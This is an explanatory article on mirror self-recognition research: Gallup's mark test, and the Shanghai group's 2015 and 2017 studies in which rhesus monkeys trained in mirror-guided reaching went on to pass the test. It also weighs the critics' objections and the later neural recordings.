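# Mu-ming Poo on self-awareness: the mirror experiments with monkeys and what they imply for machines

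## What does the mirror test measure, and why did it matter that monkeys failed it?

Mu-ming Poo is a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai who studies how synapses, the connections between neurons, change. He received his doctorate in biophysics from Johns Hopkins University in 1974 and taught at several American universities. According to the Hong Kong Institute for Advanced Study's *Professor Mu-ming Poo*, he became founding director of the academy's Institute of Neuroscience in 1999, led it until 2019, and is still its scientific director. The profile lists among his major publications a 1998 paper on how the change in a synapse depends on when the two neurons fire. He also directs the Shanghai Center for Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Technology, part of China's effort to combine brain research with computing, according to HKU's *Professor Mu-ming Poo*.

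Poo's contribution to research on self-awareness comes from two studies that he co-authored and his colleague Neng Gong led, published in *Current Biology* in 2015 and *PNAS* in 2017. In both, rhesus monkeys learned over weeks of training to pass the standard test of mirror self-recognition, which their species normally fails. How much that matters depends on what the test measures.

### Gallup's mark test

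The American psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the mirror test and first reported it in 1970. Most animals react to a mirror as if they had met another member of their species, and many never stop. Gallup wanted to know whether long exposure would change that in chimpanzees. In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), he describes keeping wild-born, preadolescent chimpanzees one at a time in a small cage in an otherwise empty room, facing a full-length mirror, for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and threatened. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to groom places they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth, blow bubbles and make faces. Researchers call it self-directed behaviour when an animal, unprompted, uses a mirror to look at or touch parts of its body that it cannot otherwise see.

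Gallup thought the chimpanzees recognised themselves, but he expected other people to distrust his impression. So he anaesthetised each animal, removed the mirror, and painted red dye on the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear. The dye had no smell, and he had checked on his own skin that he could not feel it. After the chimpanzees woke, Gallup counted how often they touched the marked spots, then brought the mirror back and counted again. Touches rose more than 25-fold. Some animals also looked at or sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye.

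The count without the mirror is the main control. If the dye itched, or if chimpanzees simply rub their brows a lot, the touches should already have shown up in that first count. Gallup also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They did not touch the marks and treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, so seeing a red mark on a face is not enough to make an animal touch its own face.

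The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected that the chimpanzees might still have been groggy during the first count and had merely returned to their normal rate of face-touching by the second. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, in *The Mirror Test* (2002), answer that many researchers wait until the anaesthetic has fully worn off, sometimes for more than 24 hours, and that some have marked chimpanzees without any anaesthetic and got the same result. They also cite a 1997 experiment by Daniel Povinelli and colleagues, who recorded touches to the unmarked brow and ear as well. The chimpanzees touched the marked side almost exclusively, which grogginess can't explain.

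### Four things that are easy to confuse

*Instrumental mirror use* means using a mirror to find or reach objects. It requires some understanding of how places in the mirror correspond to places in the room, but not self-recognition. Monkeys have this understanding. When they see food or a person reflected, they learn to turn away from the mirror towards the real thing. In a similar human case described by Gallup and colleagues, a patient with damage to the right prefrontal cortex could identify other people in a mirror but insisted that his own reflection was not him.

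*Mirror self-recognition*, which the mark test tests for, means treating the image in the mirror as an image of one's own body. *Self-awareness* is broader: knowledge of oneself as a distinct individual. Gallup notes that people born with defective sight who gained normal vision through surgery have at first reacted to their reflection as though to somebody else. Nobody would infer from this that they did not know they existed. Eyesight does not explain every such case. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites one set of mark tests in rural Kenya in which only two of 82 children passed or even turned their attention to the mark.

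*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, which Block (1995) explains in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* as what it is like to be in a given state. Human infants clearly seem to have it before they recognize themselves in a mirror, and probably before they have much self-awareness. They start to investigate a mark on their own nose at around 18 months, and develop personal pronouns and autobiographical memory only after that, yet few people would say that a baby with earache feels nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* reports wide agreement among researchers that at least all healthy adult mammals are conscious. So when a rhesus monkey ignores the dye on its face, that is not evidence that it lacks experience. Gallup distinguished having an experience from being aware of having one, and his doubts about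 monkeys were about whether they had that awareness.

### Why the failure mattered

Gallup argued that recognizing oneself in a mirror requires a self-concept. Because the observer and the reflection are the same individual, an animal can correctly infer who is in the mirror only if it has some identity to match the image to. On this view, the mirror only lets the chimpanzee show a sense of self it already had.

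In the 1970 study, Gallup also tested three species of macaque, including rhesus monkeys. After 21 days with a mirror, they showed no self-directed behaviour and ignored the dye. Gallup found this peculiar because monkeys and great apes show few qualitative differences on most tests of learning and problem-solving. He suggested that monkeys lack a sufficiently well-integrated self-concept, and that the consciousness of most primates may be directed only outward. Gallup and colleagues later argued that an animal uses knowledge of its own mind to model the minds of others, so species that fail the mirror test should also lack intentional deception, gratitude and empathy.

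Passing the test is taken as evidence of a self-concept, but failing it does not show that an animal lacks one. In Gallup's own research, chimpanzees raised in isolation failed, while wild-born ones touched the marks 13.5 times as often. When he and his colleagues housed two other isolates together for three months, both began to show preliminary signs of self-recognition, and a third that stayed alone did not. Gallup took this as support for the theory that a self-concept develops through social life, though he granted that isolation might instead impair learning. Under either explanation, an animal may fail because of how it was raised, even if its species can pass.

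### The record before 2015

Chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos passed, though not every individual did. Results for gorillas were mixed. *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, a review of 21 studies, includes one in which two of four gorillas recognised themselves and another in which four gorillas ignored their faces but showed interest in control marks on their wrists. Outside the primates, researchers reported success with bottlenose dolphins in 2001, an Asian elephant in 2006 and magpies in 2008. Gallup has never accepted these results, and Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, still hold that only humans and some great apes have given convincing evidence.

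Researchers have tried both long exposure and training to get monkeys to recognise themselves in mirrors. One team gave olive baboons up to 250 hours with a mirror, then tried without success to train one of them to recognise itself, using raisins as a reward. Gallup gave a crab-eating macaque more than 2,400 hours over five months. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* (Anderson and Gallup, 2011) describes rhesus monkeys that had lived with a mirror for years and mostly ignored it. When the experimenters moved the mirror to the other side of the cage, the monkeys went back to vigorous social displays. Five years later, the experimenters turned the mirror away for several days and then back again, and two of the monkeys attacked their reflections as if they were strangers.

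Other experiments tested possible explanations for the monkeys' failure. Because monkeys avoid eye contact, researchers set two mirrors at an angle that made it impossible. The monkeys' social responses sometimes faded, but they did not start inspecting themselves. Rhesus monkeys readily investigate the same dye marks on parts of the body they can see directly, which suggests that they don't fail the test simply because they don't care about the dye. Marmosets with chocolate paste on them did not use a mirror to explore it. In 1995 Marc Hauser and colleagues dyed the conspicuous white head tufts of cotton-top tamarins and reported self-recognition, but in 2001 they reported that they could not replicate the result. Another team trained capuchins to touch marks on visible parts of the body, but the animals still did not use their reflections to find marks on their faces.

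Given these results, too little exposure, fear of eye contact and indifference to marks can't fully explain why monkeys fail the test. But the results don't show that a monkey simply sees its reflection as a stranger. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, de Waal (2019) describes an experiment in which female capuchins made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey. Gallup drew a single line between animals that are self-aware and those that aren't, whereas de Waal proposes degrees of self-awareness, with monkeys somewhere in the middle.

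### The monkeys with head implants

In 2010 a group under Luis Populin at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that rhesus monkeys can recognize themselves in mirrors. The group had not set out to study mirrors. Its monkeys had acrylic blocks screwed to their skulls to record brain activity and eye movements, and two of them seemed to be holding up small mirrors while they groomed around the implant. The researchers gave both monkeys the mark test, and both failed.

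Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, then filmed five males that had implants and had lived with mirrors for most of their lives. Each had five one-hour sessions with a small mirror and five with the same mirror covered in black plastic. The researchers filmed before the daily cleaning of the implant so that fresh irritation would not prompt grooming. A second experiment repeated the comparison with a larger mirror, 12 by 24 inches. The monkeys touched the implant area and their genitals almost ten times as often when the small mirror was uncovered as when it was covered. Social displays at the large mirror mostly stopped within the first session. Monkeys without implants showed no such interest in themselves, and Rajala and colleagues proposed that the implant acted as a "super mark", conspicuous enough to make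 a monkey look, unlike a dab of dye.

Anderson and Gallup were unpersuaded. A mark test works only if the animal cannot know about the mark until it sees it, and a monkey can surely feel a block screwed to its skull. They also pointed out that macaques will reach up for an object hanging above them when they see its reflection. A monkey reaching for a lump on its head might be using the mirror in the same instrumental way. They also objected that the study did not report how often the monkeys handled the implant while looking elsewhere. They proposed removing the implants, letting the wounds heal, and repeating the standard mark test.

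Populin answered the first point in *Are monkeys self-aware?* (2010), telling Schipani that covering the mirror should have made no difference if the monkeys were only scratching an itch. His reply is fair but weaker than it sounds. The tenfold increase was in touches made while looking at the mirror, and the monkeys looked at the bare mirror about three times as often as at the covered one, so some of the increase would appear even if touching and looking were unrelated. The result is also more doubtful because the observers who scored the behavior knew the hypothesis, and because the study left out a sixth implanted monkey that showed no interest in the mirror.

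The genital inspection is harder for the critics to dismiss, because the monkey had no implant to guide his hand. After surgeons temporarily removed his implant, this one monkey stopped grooming his head at the mirror and began examining his genitals in it. But a monkey can see some of that region by bending over, and one does so in the group's own footage before it turns to the mirror. Gallup watched the videos and found them unconvincing, while Charles Snowdon, a Wisconsin psychologist outside the project, saw "some evidence of precursors of mirror recognition". The study suggests that a monkey gets further when it can both see and feel the thing on its head, but it does not settle whether rhesus monkeys recognise themselves. De Waal calls what the monkeys passed a "Felt Mark Test".

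### A missing self, or a missing skill

By the time of the Shanghai experiments, there were two competing explanations for the monkeys' failure. Gallup's was that monkeys lack a self-concept good enough to match to the image. The other was that the test was at fault. The Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (2017) describes this as an open controversy and identifies a skill that monkeys may lack.

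To touch a mark on its brow, an animal has to convert a place it sees in the mirror into an arm movement towards a spot it cannot see directly. It needs proprioception, the sense of where one's body and limbs are without looking, and it must have learned which felt arm position matches which place in the mirror. The Shanghai group calls this link visual-proprioceptive association. A monkey might have bodily self-consciousness, the sense of owning a body that occupies a particular place, and still fail the test because it lacks this link. Gallup noted in a 1977 footnote that self-recognition presupposes a high degree of equivalence between the senses, which experimenters had until recently struggled to demonstrate in monkeys. But monkeys can't lack the skill entirely, since some macaques reached up for objects above their heads, so if they fail for lack of skill, they are probably not precise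 enough.

To separate the two explanations, researchers can teach a monkey to use a mirror to reach accurately for things that are not part of its body. If the monkey has no self-concept, it should get better at finding objects but still ignore its face. If it lacked only this skill, it should start to inspect itself without being taught to.

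## What were the monkeys taught, and what did they do afterwards?

In its first study, the Shanghai group taught monkeys to touch their own faces. After critics objected, it ran a second study in which the monkeys learned to reach for a target away from their bodies.

### 2015: a hot spot on the face

Liangtang Chang ran the first study with other members of Gong's team, and Poo gave help and guidance, according to 生物通's *上海生科院973项目发表Cell子刊文章解析自我识别行为* (2015), a Chinese Academy of Sciences release printed with the paper's abstract. Seven rhesus monkeys received training. Four others of about the same age had time to get used to the mirror but no training.

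During training, each monkey sat in a restraining chair in front of a mirror while an experimenter shone a high-power laser on its face. The beam made a spot of light and felt hot, so the monkey reached up to scratch. In the mirror it could see the spot and its own hand touching it. It also got food for each touch. Live Science's *Can Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?* describes "mild irritation", while Ewen Callaway, in Scientific American's *Monkeys Seem to Recognize Their Reflections*, calls the beam painful.

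In this visual-somatosensory training, the monkey at first uses the heat to place its hand and doesn't need to see the spot. But the heat and the spot always occur together, and after enough trials the monkey can find the spot by sight alone. The researchers checked this by switching to a low-power laser that the monkey could not feel, so the monkey could find the spot only by looking in the mirror.

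The training took 12 to 38 days, and the monkeys touched the spot up to 95% of the time, according to *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2017), a commentary on the group's work. The monkeys kept touching it when there was no heat or food.

The researchers then tried other marks. One was an odourless dye, as in Gallup's mark test. Another was added to a live video of the monkey's own face, arranged to look like a mirror image. The trained monkeys touched the matching place on their faces. They could not have felt or smelled the video mark because nothing was on their skin, so the video test is a useful check on the other two. The four untrained monkeys failed every mark test.

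The researchers also watched the monkeys in their home cages, which had floor-to-ceiling mirrors. Five of the seven trained monkeys showed self-directed behaviour. They touched a mark on the face or ear and then looked at their fingers, smelled them or licked them. They came close to the mirrors, pulled at the hair on their faces and heads, and twisted and spread their legs to look at their genitals. The untrained monkeys did none of this. Gong told Live Science that the effect lasted at least a year and that untrained monkeys did not pick it up from trained ones.

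Callaway writes that five of the seven monkeys passed the mark test, whereas according to the abstract, five of the seven showed self-directed behaviour in the home cage. The two descriptions overlap, because the abstract's examples of such behaviour include touching a mark. All seven learned to touch the light while in the chair.

The monkeys could have produced these results without recognizing themselves. After earning hundreds of treats in front of a mirror, they may have learned to touch their own faces whenever they saw a monkey with a spot on its face. To test this, the researchers put trained monkeys in a cage with an untrained monkey that had a mark on its face. Engelking reports in *Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in a Mirror* that the trained monkeys rubbed and licked the other animal's mark and did not paw at their own faces. So they had not learned that simple rule, but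 they could still have learned a narrower one that applies only to faces in mirrors.

### Why the group needed a second experiment

In the 2015 training, the monkeys spent weeks touching a mark on their faces for food. Their later success with dye is weak evidence because the researchers had taught them the response that the mark test is meant to detect. In the abstract of his Lyon talk, *Mirror Self-Recognition in Monkeys*, Gong (2017) acknowledged the controversy over whether the monkeys had merely acquired a conditioned response.

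The objection predates the study. In 1981 Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to use a mirror to peck at marks on their own bodies. Gallup and colleagues complained in 2002 that Epstein had trained the response itself, rather than training the skills that precede it and then giving the mark test. They added that if the pigeons had learned what chimpanzees know, the birds should also have started to preen in front of the mirror, which they did not.

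On that second point the Shanghai monkeys did better than the pigeons, because nobody had given them food for looking at their genitals. But the four control monkeys had no training, so they missed the laser's heat, the treats for touching their faces, and the pairing of sight with sensation. Any of these might have made the trained monkeys more likely to touch themselves near a mirror. A group that got the laser and the food with no mirror in the room would have helped to separate these effects.

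Gong summed up the 2015 result by saying that monkeys have the "hardware" for self-recognition but need training to acquire the "software". The study could not show whether that software was more than the skill of using a mirror to reach accurately.

### 2017: a light on a board

In the second study, *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys after learning precise visual-proprioceptive association* (2017), Chang, Shikun Zhang, Poo and Gong set out to teach only mirror-guided reaching. Poo had a larger formal role this time; the Institute of Neuroscience names him and Gong as joint supervisors. The group trained three male monkeys and compared them with untrained ones.

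Each monkey sat in a chair facing a mirror, with its head fixed in place. The experimenters pointed a weak laser at a board next to the monkey, so that the monkey could see the spot only in the mirror. To get food, it had to touch the spot with precise aim and timing.

Monkeys that use a mirror to find food normally turn round and look directly at the food as they reach for it. A monkey whose head is fixed can't do this, so it has to rely on the mirror and on proprioception for the whole reach. It also has to be more precise, because a rough idea of where things are is enough to grab a piece of fruit, but not to put a finger on a small mark.

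According to Liu and colleagues, the monkeys needed two to four weeks of training. Their success rate reached 100% and stayed high when the food stopped. Annika Paukner, a primate researcher at the US National Institutes of Health who was not involved, pointed out in Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware* that most studies end training once the animals perform perfectly, whereas this group continued for another two weeks or so. She thought the extra practice might have taught the monkeys how a mirror works, as well as how to find a spot.

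News reports misdescribed the method. The same Popular Science article describes the main training as touching a light on the face, and Gizmodo calls the method by the name of the 2015 one. The difference matters because training on the face would have left the second study open to the same objection as the first. Gong states in a talk abstract that the second method involved no training on the monkey's face or body.

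### What the monkey has to learn

A worked example shows what the skill consists of. The distances are invented, but the geometry holds for any flat mirror.

Let *x* be the distance in centimetres in front of the mirror, *y* the distance to the monkey's right, and *z* the height above its eyes. The monkey faces the mirror from 20 cm away, so its eyes are at (20, 0, 0). The spot on the board is at (30, 25, 0), which is 25 cm to the right of the monkey's eyes and 10 cm behind them, where a monkey with a fixed head can't see it directly.

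A flat mirror changes the sign of *x* and leaves *y* and *z* unchanged. The spot therefore appears at (−30, 25, 0), 30 cm behind the glass. To the monkey, it looks 50 cm ahead and 25 cm to the right. If the monkey reaches for where it sees the spot, its hand hits the mirror. To touch the spot, it has to reach to the right and slightly backwards.

If the eyes are *e* cm from the mirror and the spot appears *s* cm ahead of them, the real spot is 2*e* − *s* cm ahead. A negative number means the spot is behind the eyes. Here, 2 × 20 − 50 = −10, so the spot is 10 cm behind them.

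Over many trials, the monkey learns which felt arm position brings its hand to the spot for each place the spot can appear in the mirror. This is the visual-proprioceptive association. Seeing its reflected hand can help, because the reflected hand touches the reflected spot exactly when the real hand touches the real spot. But the mirror reverses depth, so the monkey has to pull its real hand back to make the reflected hand move farther away.

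Now suppose the experimenter moves the light to the monkey's right cheek, 4 cm right of the midline and 5 cm below the eyes.

| Spot | Real position | Position in the mirror | Appears ahead of the eyes by | Is really ahead of the eyes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the board | (30, 25, 0) | (−30, 25, 0) | 50 cm | −10 cm (behind) |
| On the right cheek | (20, 4, −5) | (−20, 4, −5) | 40 cm | 0 cm |

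The rule that worked for the board also works for the cheek, since 2 × 20 − 40 = 0, the plane of the monkey's own face. The monkey is also already in the habit of reaching for a spot of light and expects a reward for doing so.

The monkey has not practised this arm position, however. It also feels the touch on its face as well as on its finger, which never happened with the board. And the spot is now in the middle of a monkey's face, which an untrained rhesus monkey treats as a stranger's.

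### From the board to the face

All three monkeys touched the right place when the experimenters shone the light on their faces. According to Gizmodo, the monkeys could not do this before the training.

This was a real advance on 2015, since the researchers had not taught the monkeys to touch their faces. But it does not show that the monkeys recognised themselves. As the example shows, a monkey that treats the light as one more target and reaches for where it really is will touch its own cheek, without needing to know whose face it is looking at.

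The researchers then moved further from the training conditions by replacing the light with a dye mark, applied without the monkeys' knowledge. All three monkeys passed this standard mark test, first in the chair and then in the home cage. They wiped at the dye and sniffed it, according to *Monkeys taught to pass mirror self-awareness test* (2017), a Phys.org report. The sniffing is informative because the monkeys had earned food only for reaching the right place, not for what they did with their fingers afterwards.

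In the home cage, *e* also changes as the monkey moves about. In the chair it never varied, so a monkey could in principle have memorised an arm position for each place in the mirror. At 60 cm from the glass, the cheek that used to appear 40 cm ahead appears 120 cm ahead, so those positions no longer work. A monkey that takes the reflected face for its own doesn't need them, because its cheek is always in the same place relative to its hand. Passing in the cage is therefore better evidence than passing in the chair, though a monkey could also pass by watching its reflected hand and steering it to the mark.

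As in 2015, the researchers checked whether the trained monkeys would respond to any monkey they saw. They put a trained and an untrained monkey in one cage, separated by either clear glass or a mirror. The two animals interacted socially through the glass. With the mirror, only the trained monkey made the touching response. Trained monkeys therefore behaved differently towards a reflection than towards a real neighbour, while the untrained monkeys continued to treat their reflections as other monkeys.

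### What they did unprompted

The trained monkeys used the mirror in their home cage to look at parts of themselves they could not otherwise see, although there was no mark to find and no food on offer. The researchers counted looking at the genitals separately from looking at other parts, and the trained monkeys scored higher than untrained ones on both.

The split is useful because specialists disagree about whether genital inspection is a sign of self-awareness. Abigail Rajala, who co-wrote the 2010 study of monkeys with head implants, told Popular Science that she thinks it is, while Paukner thinks it probably isn't. Both were impressed that these monkeys had inspected their faces in their own time. "That's what I would expect to see from a great ape," Paukner said. She was not sure that the monkeys' sense of themselves had changed, and thought that perhaps only their understanding of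 mirrors had.

This result is the most direct evidence on whether monkeys that fail the mirror test lack a self-concept or a skill, and it is what one would expect if they lack a skill. Chang and colleagues concluded that earlier monkeys had failed because they lacked the visual-proprioceptive association, and that bodily self-consciousness may exist in many more species than people had thought. They based this on three trained animals, and their conclusion concerns the sense of having a body, which is narrower than the self-awareness that several news reports attributed to the monkeys.

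Researchers at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, later used a related method on one female Japanese macaque, a close relative of the rhesus monkey. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* describes how they seated her in front of a full-body mirror while an experimenter gently touched her and moved her limbs. After two weeks, they shone a laser pointer on parts of her body that she could see only in the mirror, and she repeatedly touched the right place. She also began to groom such areas unprompted. She got a little food to keep her calm, but never as a reward for touching or inspecting herself, so food rewards do not seem necessary, at least for this animal. But because the experimenter handled her body throughout the training, the study did not repeat the distinctive feature of the 2017 experiment, which trained monkeys only on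 something outside themselves.

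## Does passing after training show self-awareness?

There are three explanations for the trained monkeys' behaviour. Chang and colleagues, the Shanghai group, argue that rhesus monkeys already had a bodily self and lacked only a skill, which they learned through training. Training may instead have given the monkeys an entirely new ability to recognise themselves. Sceptics such as Gallup argue that the training produced a conditioned response that only looks like self-recognition.

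Training may have supplied a missing skill or created a new ability. In either case, the monkeys now recognise themselves and should behave in much the same way. If they learned only a conditioned response, they should behave differently.

| | If the monkey recognises itself | If it has a conditioned response | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted self-inspection | It examines parts of its body that have no mark on them | It ignores unmarked parts, which never earned it food | Five of seven monkeys in 2015, and the trained monkeys in 2017, examined themselves |
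| Marks in new places | It finds marks anywhere on its body | It does worse the less a mark resembles the training | The 2017 monkeys trained on a board and then found marks on their faces |
| Retention | It keeps the ability without rewards | It stops touching marks some time after the food stops | Touching continued without food, and Gong said the 2015 effect lasted at least a year |

All three results support self-recognition, but two of them only weakly. Animals can keep a well-practised habit for a long time, so a year's retention is weak evidence. And a monkey that has learned to reach for things using a mirror can find a spot on its face whether or not it recognises itself.

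Unprompted self-inspection is better evidence, and it is also the usual criterion. According to *Wild recognition* (2025), a report of mark tests on wild baboons, an animal shows self-recognition when it spontaneously starts using the mirror to examine itself and stops reacting to the reflection as if it were another animal. The 2015 monkeys spread their own legs to see their genitals in the mirror, which makes it harder to believe that they thought they were looking at another monkey's.

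### Did the monkeys just learn the answers?

Gallup used two analogies to explain his objection to reporters in 2015. He asked Scientific American whether people would become more intelligent if he taught them the correct answers to an IQ test. He also told Live Science that he could probably train a pigeon to pick the right answers on the entrance exam for American graduate schools, and asked whether it would then be qualified for Harvard. Gallup and Anderson have called the monkeys' behaviour a mere "simulation" of self-recognition, according to Boyle's *Mirror Self-Recognition and Self-Identification*.

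The analogies fit the mark test in the first study, where the monkeys had practised the response that counted as passing. They fit the second study less well. If somebody fails a written IQ test because they can't read, reading lessons will raise their score without teaching them any of the answers. The board training was more like those lessons if it taught the monkeys only how to reach with the help of a mirror.

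Diana Reiss, a psychologist at Hunter College who had worked on mirror tests with dolphins and elephants, distinguished animals that use a mirror spontaneously from monkeys that do so after extensive training. But many children get some training too. Popular Science points out that Western parents show babies their reflections and repeatedly tell them who it is, and nobody concludes that a toddler's self-recognition is fake.

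Populin told Live Science that the 2015 result supported his group's conclusions, and Toda and Platt (2015) wrote in *Animal Cognition* that it closed a gap in the evolutionary continuity of animal minds.

De Waal scathingly compared the trained responses to the literary talent of a monkey taught to type a line from *Hamlet*. He also objected that the 2015 monkeys touched marks wherever they saw them, including on walls and on other monkeys. A monkey this interested in marks may touch one on itself for the same reason that it touches one on a wall, so the touches on other monkeys, which had seemed to count in the 2015 monkeys' favour, are a reason for doubt. A chimpanzee's touch in Gallup's experiment was informative because nobody had ever rewarded the chimpanzee for touching spots.

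De Waal does not discuss the 2017 study, but his complaint also applies to its mark tests, because the monkeys had earned food for touching spots on a board. His complaint does not explain why they examined themselves when there was no mark.

De Waal doesn't dismiss training altogether. In his gradualist view, self-awareness may build up in layers, and every animal has some of it, since a monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will bear its weight. Training, or a mark that they can feel as well as see, can "lift" macaques closer to self-recognition. This view fits the Shanghai results, but it may be too flexible, because it is hard to think of a result that it would rule out. To test it, researchers would need to specify the layers and say which one a trained monkey has gained. De Waal also asks for a much larger set of tests, including some that don't depend on vision.

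Liu and colleagues accept that the monkeys in the 2015 study may have shown a conditioned response. They think the second study answers this objection, largely because trained monkeys responded differently to a mirror and to a neighbour behind glass. But the monkeys could have learned a rule that applies only to mirrors. A reflection moves exactly when the viewer moves, and a monkey could learn to use that cue without concluding that it is seeing itself.

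### A missing skill or a new ability?

Even if the monkeys do recognise themselves after training, their behaviour afterwards can't show whether they already had a self to recognise. Evidence for that has to come from what they could do before training, or from how the change came about.

In 2015 Gong, not Poo, compared the monkey brain's "hardware" with trained "software", but the comparison leaves this question open. Training created something new if the software is self-recognition itself, but only removed an obstacle if the software is the skill of reaching by mirror. The group was cautious that year. *Mirror-Induced Self-Directed Behaviors in Rhesus Monkeys after Visual-Somatosensory Training* (2015) describes behaviours "resembling mirror self-recognition" in its abstract, and Gong told Scientific American that whether monkeys are self-aware is "difficult to resolve". The group first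 attributed earlier failures to a missing association, rather than a missing bodily self, in 2017.

Macaques clearly have some sense of their own bodies and actions without any mirror training. De Waal mentions that they can tell a cursor they control on a computer screen from one that moves by itself. Boyle, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that self-recognition requires more than such abilities. An animal can steer a cursor by watching the screen without identifying anything on it as itself. To recognise its reflection, it needs a thought like "that's me", in which it thinks of itself as one object among others. Boyle calls this objective self-awareness. It doesn't have to involve thoughts about one's own mind, so Boyle also rejects Gallup's richer self-concept.

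Boyle cites an experiment that is awkward for the Shanghai group. In 1987 Shoji Itakura taught Japanese macaques to guide their hands using a mirror, in tasks ranging from choosing a box containing food to pressing a series of lit keys in the right order. The monkeys still failed tests of self-recognition.

The missing-skill account could still be right despite this if Itakura's monkeys were less precise than the Shanghai ones. But that explanation could be given for any monkey that fails. Researchers could test it by training several groups to different levels of accuracy and seeing whether self-inspection appears above some threshold. They could also give another group the same food, in front of the same mirror, for touching a spot the monkeys can see directly. If those monkeys also began to examine themselves, the visual-proprioceptive association would not explain the change.

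On this account, the board training should also help apes that fail the test, if they lack the same skill. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas* (2025) reports that, on average, only a quarter to a third of the nonhuman animals tested pass, whereas all three monkeys trained on the board passed.

Bretas, Tia and colleagues (2022), in *Multisensory integration and belief in the self*, describe a hypothetical scenario, based on their experience with a single trained animal, in which a macaque might develop an ability that macaques do not have innately. The macaque first takes its reflection for another monkey. It then discovers that it can control the other monkey's movements, that the soft-looking fur is cold and hard to the touch, and that the same individual is always there. It may simply learn to ignore the mirror, as many macaques do, or it may combine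 what it sees with what it feels and come to believe that the monkey is itself. This scenario is closer to the new-ability account, although the macaque must already feel its own body to compare that feeling with the image.

The timing of the change might help to decide. If monkeys lack only a skill, they should begin to examine themselves soon after they can reach accurately, but there may be a delay if they have to form a new belief about the reflection. Liu and colleagues list the moment of transition among their open questions. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025) reports pinpointing this moment in fish, which first attacked and examined their reflections and later seemed to explore how the mirror worked. A similarly detailed record of monkeys during training would be useful.

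Recent theoretical work has not settled the matter, and no other laboratory seems to have repeated the board training. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025) reviews Alain Morin's argument that an animal could pass just by matching the movements it feels to the movements it sees. Humans instead rely on a mental image of their own face, which is why they can recognise themselves in a still photograph. A marked photograph of a trained monkey would give it no movement to match, so it would be a harder test than the live video the Shanghai group used.

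*Mirror-induced origination process of human self-consciousness* (2026) proposes that animals that fail the mirror test have a bodily self but lack a "mental self". The trained monkeys are a problem for this idea, because either a few weeks of reaching for a spot of light gave them a mental self, or an animal can pass the test without one.

### Could the training help patients?

The Shanghai group suggested that similar training might help people who cannot recognise themselves in a mirror. The press release, *Monkeys can learn to see themselves in the mirror* (2015), mentions autism, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, and quotes the researchers as saying that "even partial restoration" could be desirable. Liu and colleagues repeat the suggestion for schizophrenia.

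So far, very little evidence suggests that this training could help patients. Both studies used healthy monkeys that had never recognised themselves in mirrors, whereas many patients have lost that ability through illness or injury, so their problem may lie in what Gong calls the hardware. Lessons in how mirrors work would probably not have helped the patient with prefrontal damage, who already recognised other people in them. Liu and colleagues describe people with schizophrenia as having difficulty telling their own movements and thoughts from other people's. Reaching for a spot of light would exercise at most part of that ability.

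### What the neurons did

*Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, a RIKEN study, examined the brain of its one trained macaque. The secondary somatosensory cortex processes touch, but some of its neurons also respond to sight, and a single neuron may respond to touch across a large part of the body. This makes the area a plausible place for the brain to connect the feeling of a body with the sight of one.

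After the mirror training, the researchers lowered electrodes into this region on both sides of the brain and recorded 822 neurons, one at a time. Of these, 124 responded to something the monkey saw, including 36 that responded to things it saw through the mirror. In one test, an experimenter moved a hand towards the monkey's abdomen without touching it. One neuron kept responding when an opaque plate blocked the direct view and the monkey could see the hand only in the mirror.

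Such a neuron might only be responding to a hand near the abdomen, with the mirror showing where the hand is. Six other neurons are more interesting because they responded to the mirror image itself. One fired when a hand approached the reflection of the monkey's face, and responded similarly when a hand approached the real face. This could happen because the brain treated the reflected face as the monkey's own, or because the neuron responds to a hand near any face. A different neuron fired when the experimenter touched their own cheek, so another monkey's face would have been a useful comparison.

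The team also moved the monkey's arm so that its hand touched various things. Seven neurons responded when the hand touched the monkey's own body, and five responded only when it touched the experimenter or an object. One of the seven fired when the hand touched the mouth, but not when the experimenter put an object between the hand and the mouth.

The study shows that such neurons can exist in a macaque that has learned to use a mirror, but not how common they are among macaques. The experimenters judged most responses by watching and listening during the session, with a second person checking, and recorded only 12 responsive neurons alongside a video of the task. More importantly for the dispute, they made no recordings before the mirror training. Mirror responses that existed before training would support the missing-skill account, whereas responses that appeared only during training would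 mean that something new had developed. The team acknowledges that this remains to be tested and that the responses alone do not establish conscious self-recognition, but speculates that they are "at most a single step below awareness".

### From recognising a body to having experiences

A monkey that recognises itself in a mirror may still have only a limited kind of self-awareness. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* (2023) classes mirror self-recognition as basic, because it probably requires only knowing how one's own body moves. Tests without mirrors offer better evidence that macaques know something about their own minds. The neuroscientist Lori Marino told Gizmodo that rhesus macaques do as well as undergraduates at telling stimuli apart, and that their pattern of responses suggests they can judge whether they know the answer.

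None of these experiments tests for phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, though the term "bodily self-consciousness" can obscure this. Chang and colleagues infer bodily self-consciousness from observable behaviour, such as reaching and self-inspection, and not from any measure of experience. To conclude from that behaviour that the monkeys have subjective experience, one would have to assume that an animal needs it to match a reflection to its own body.

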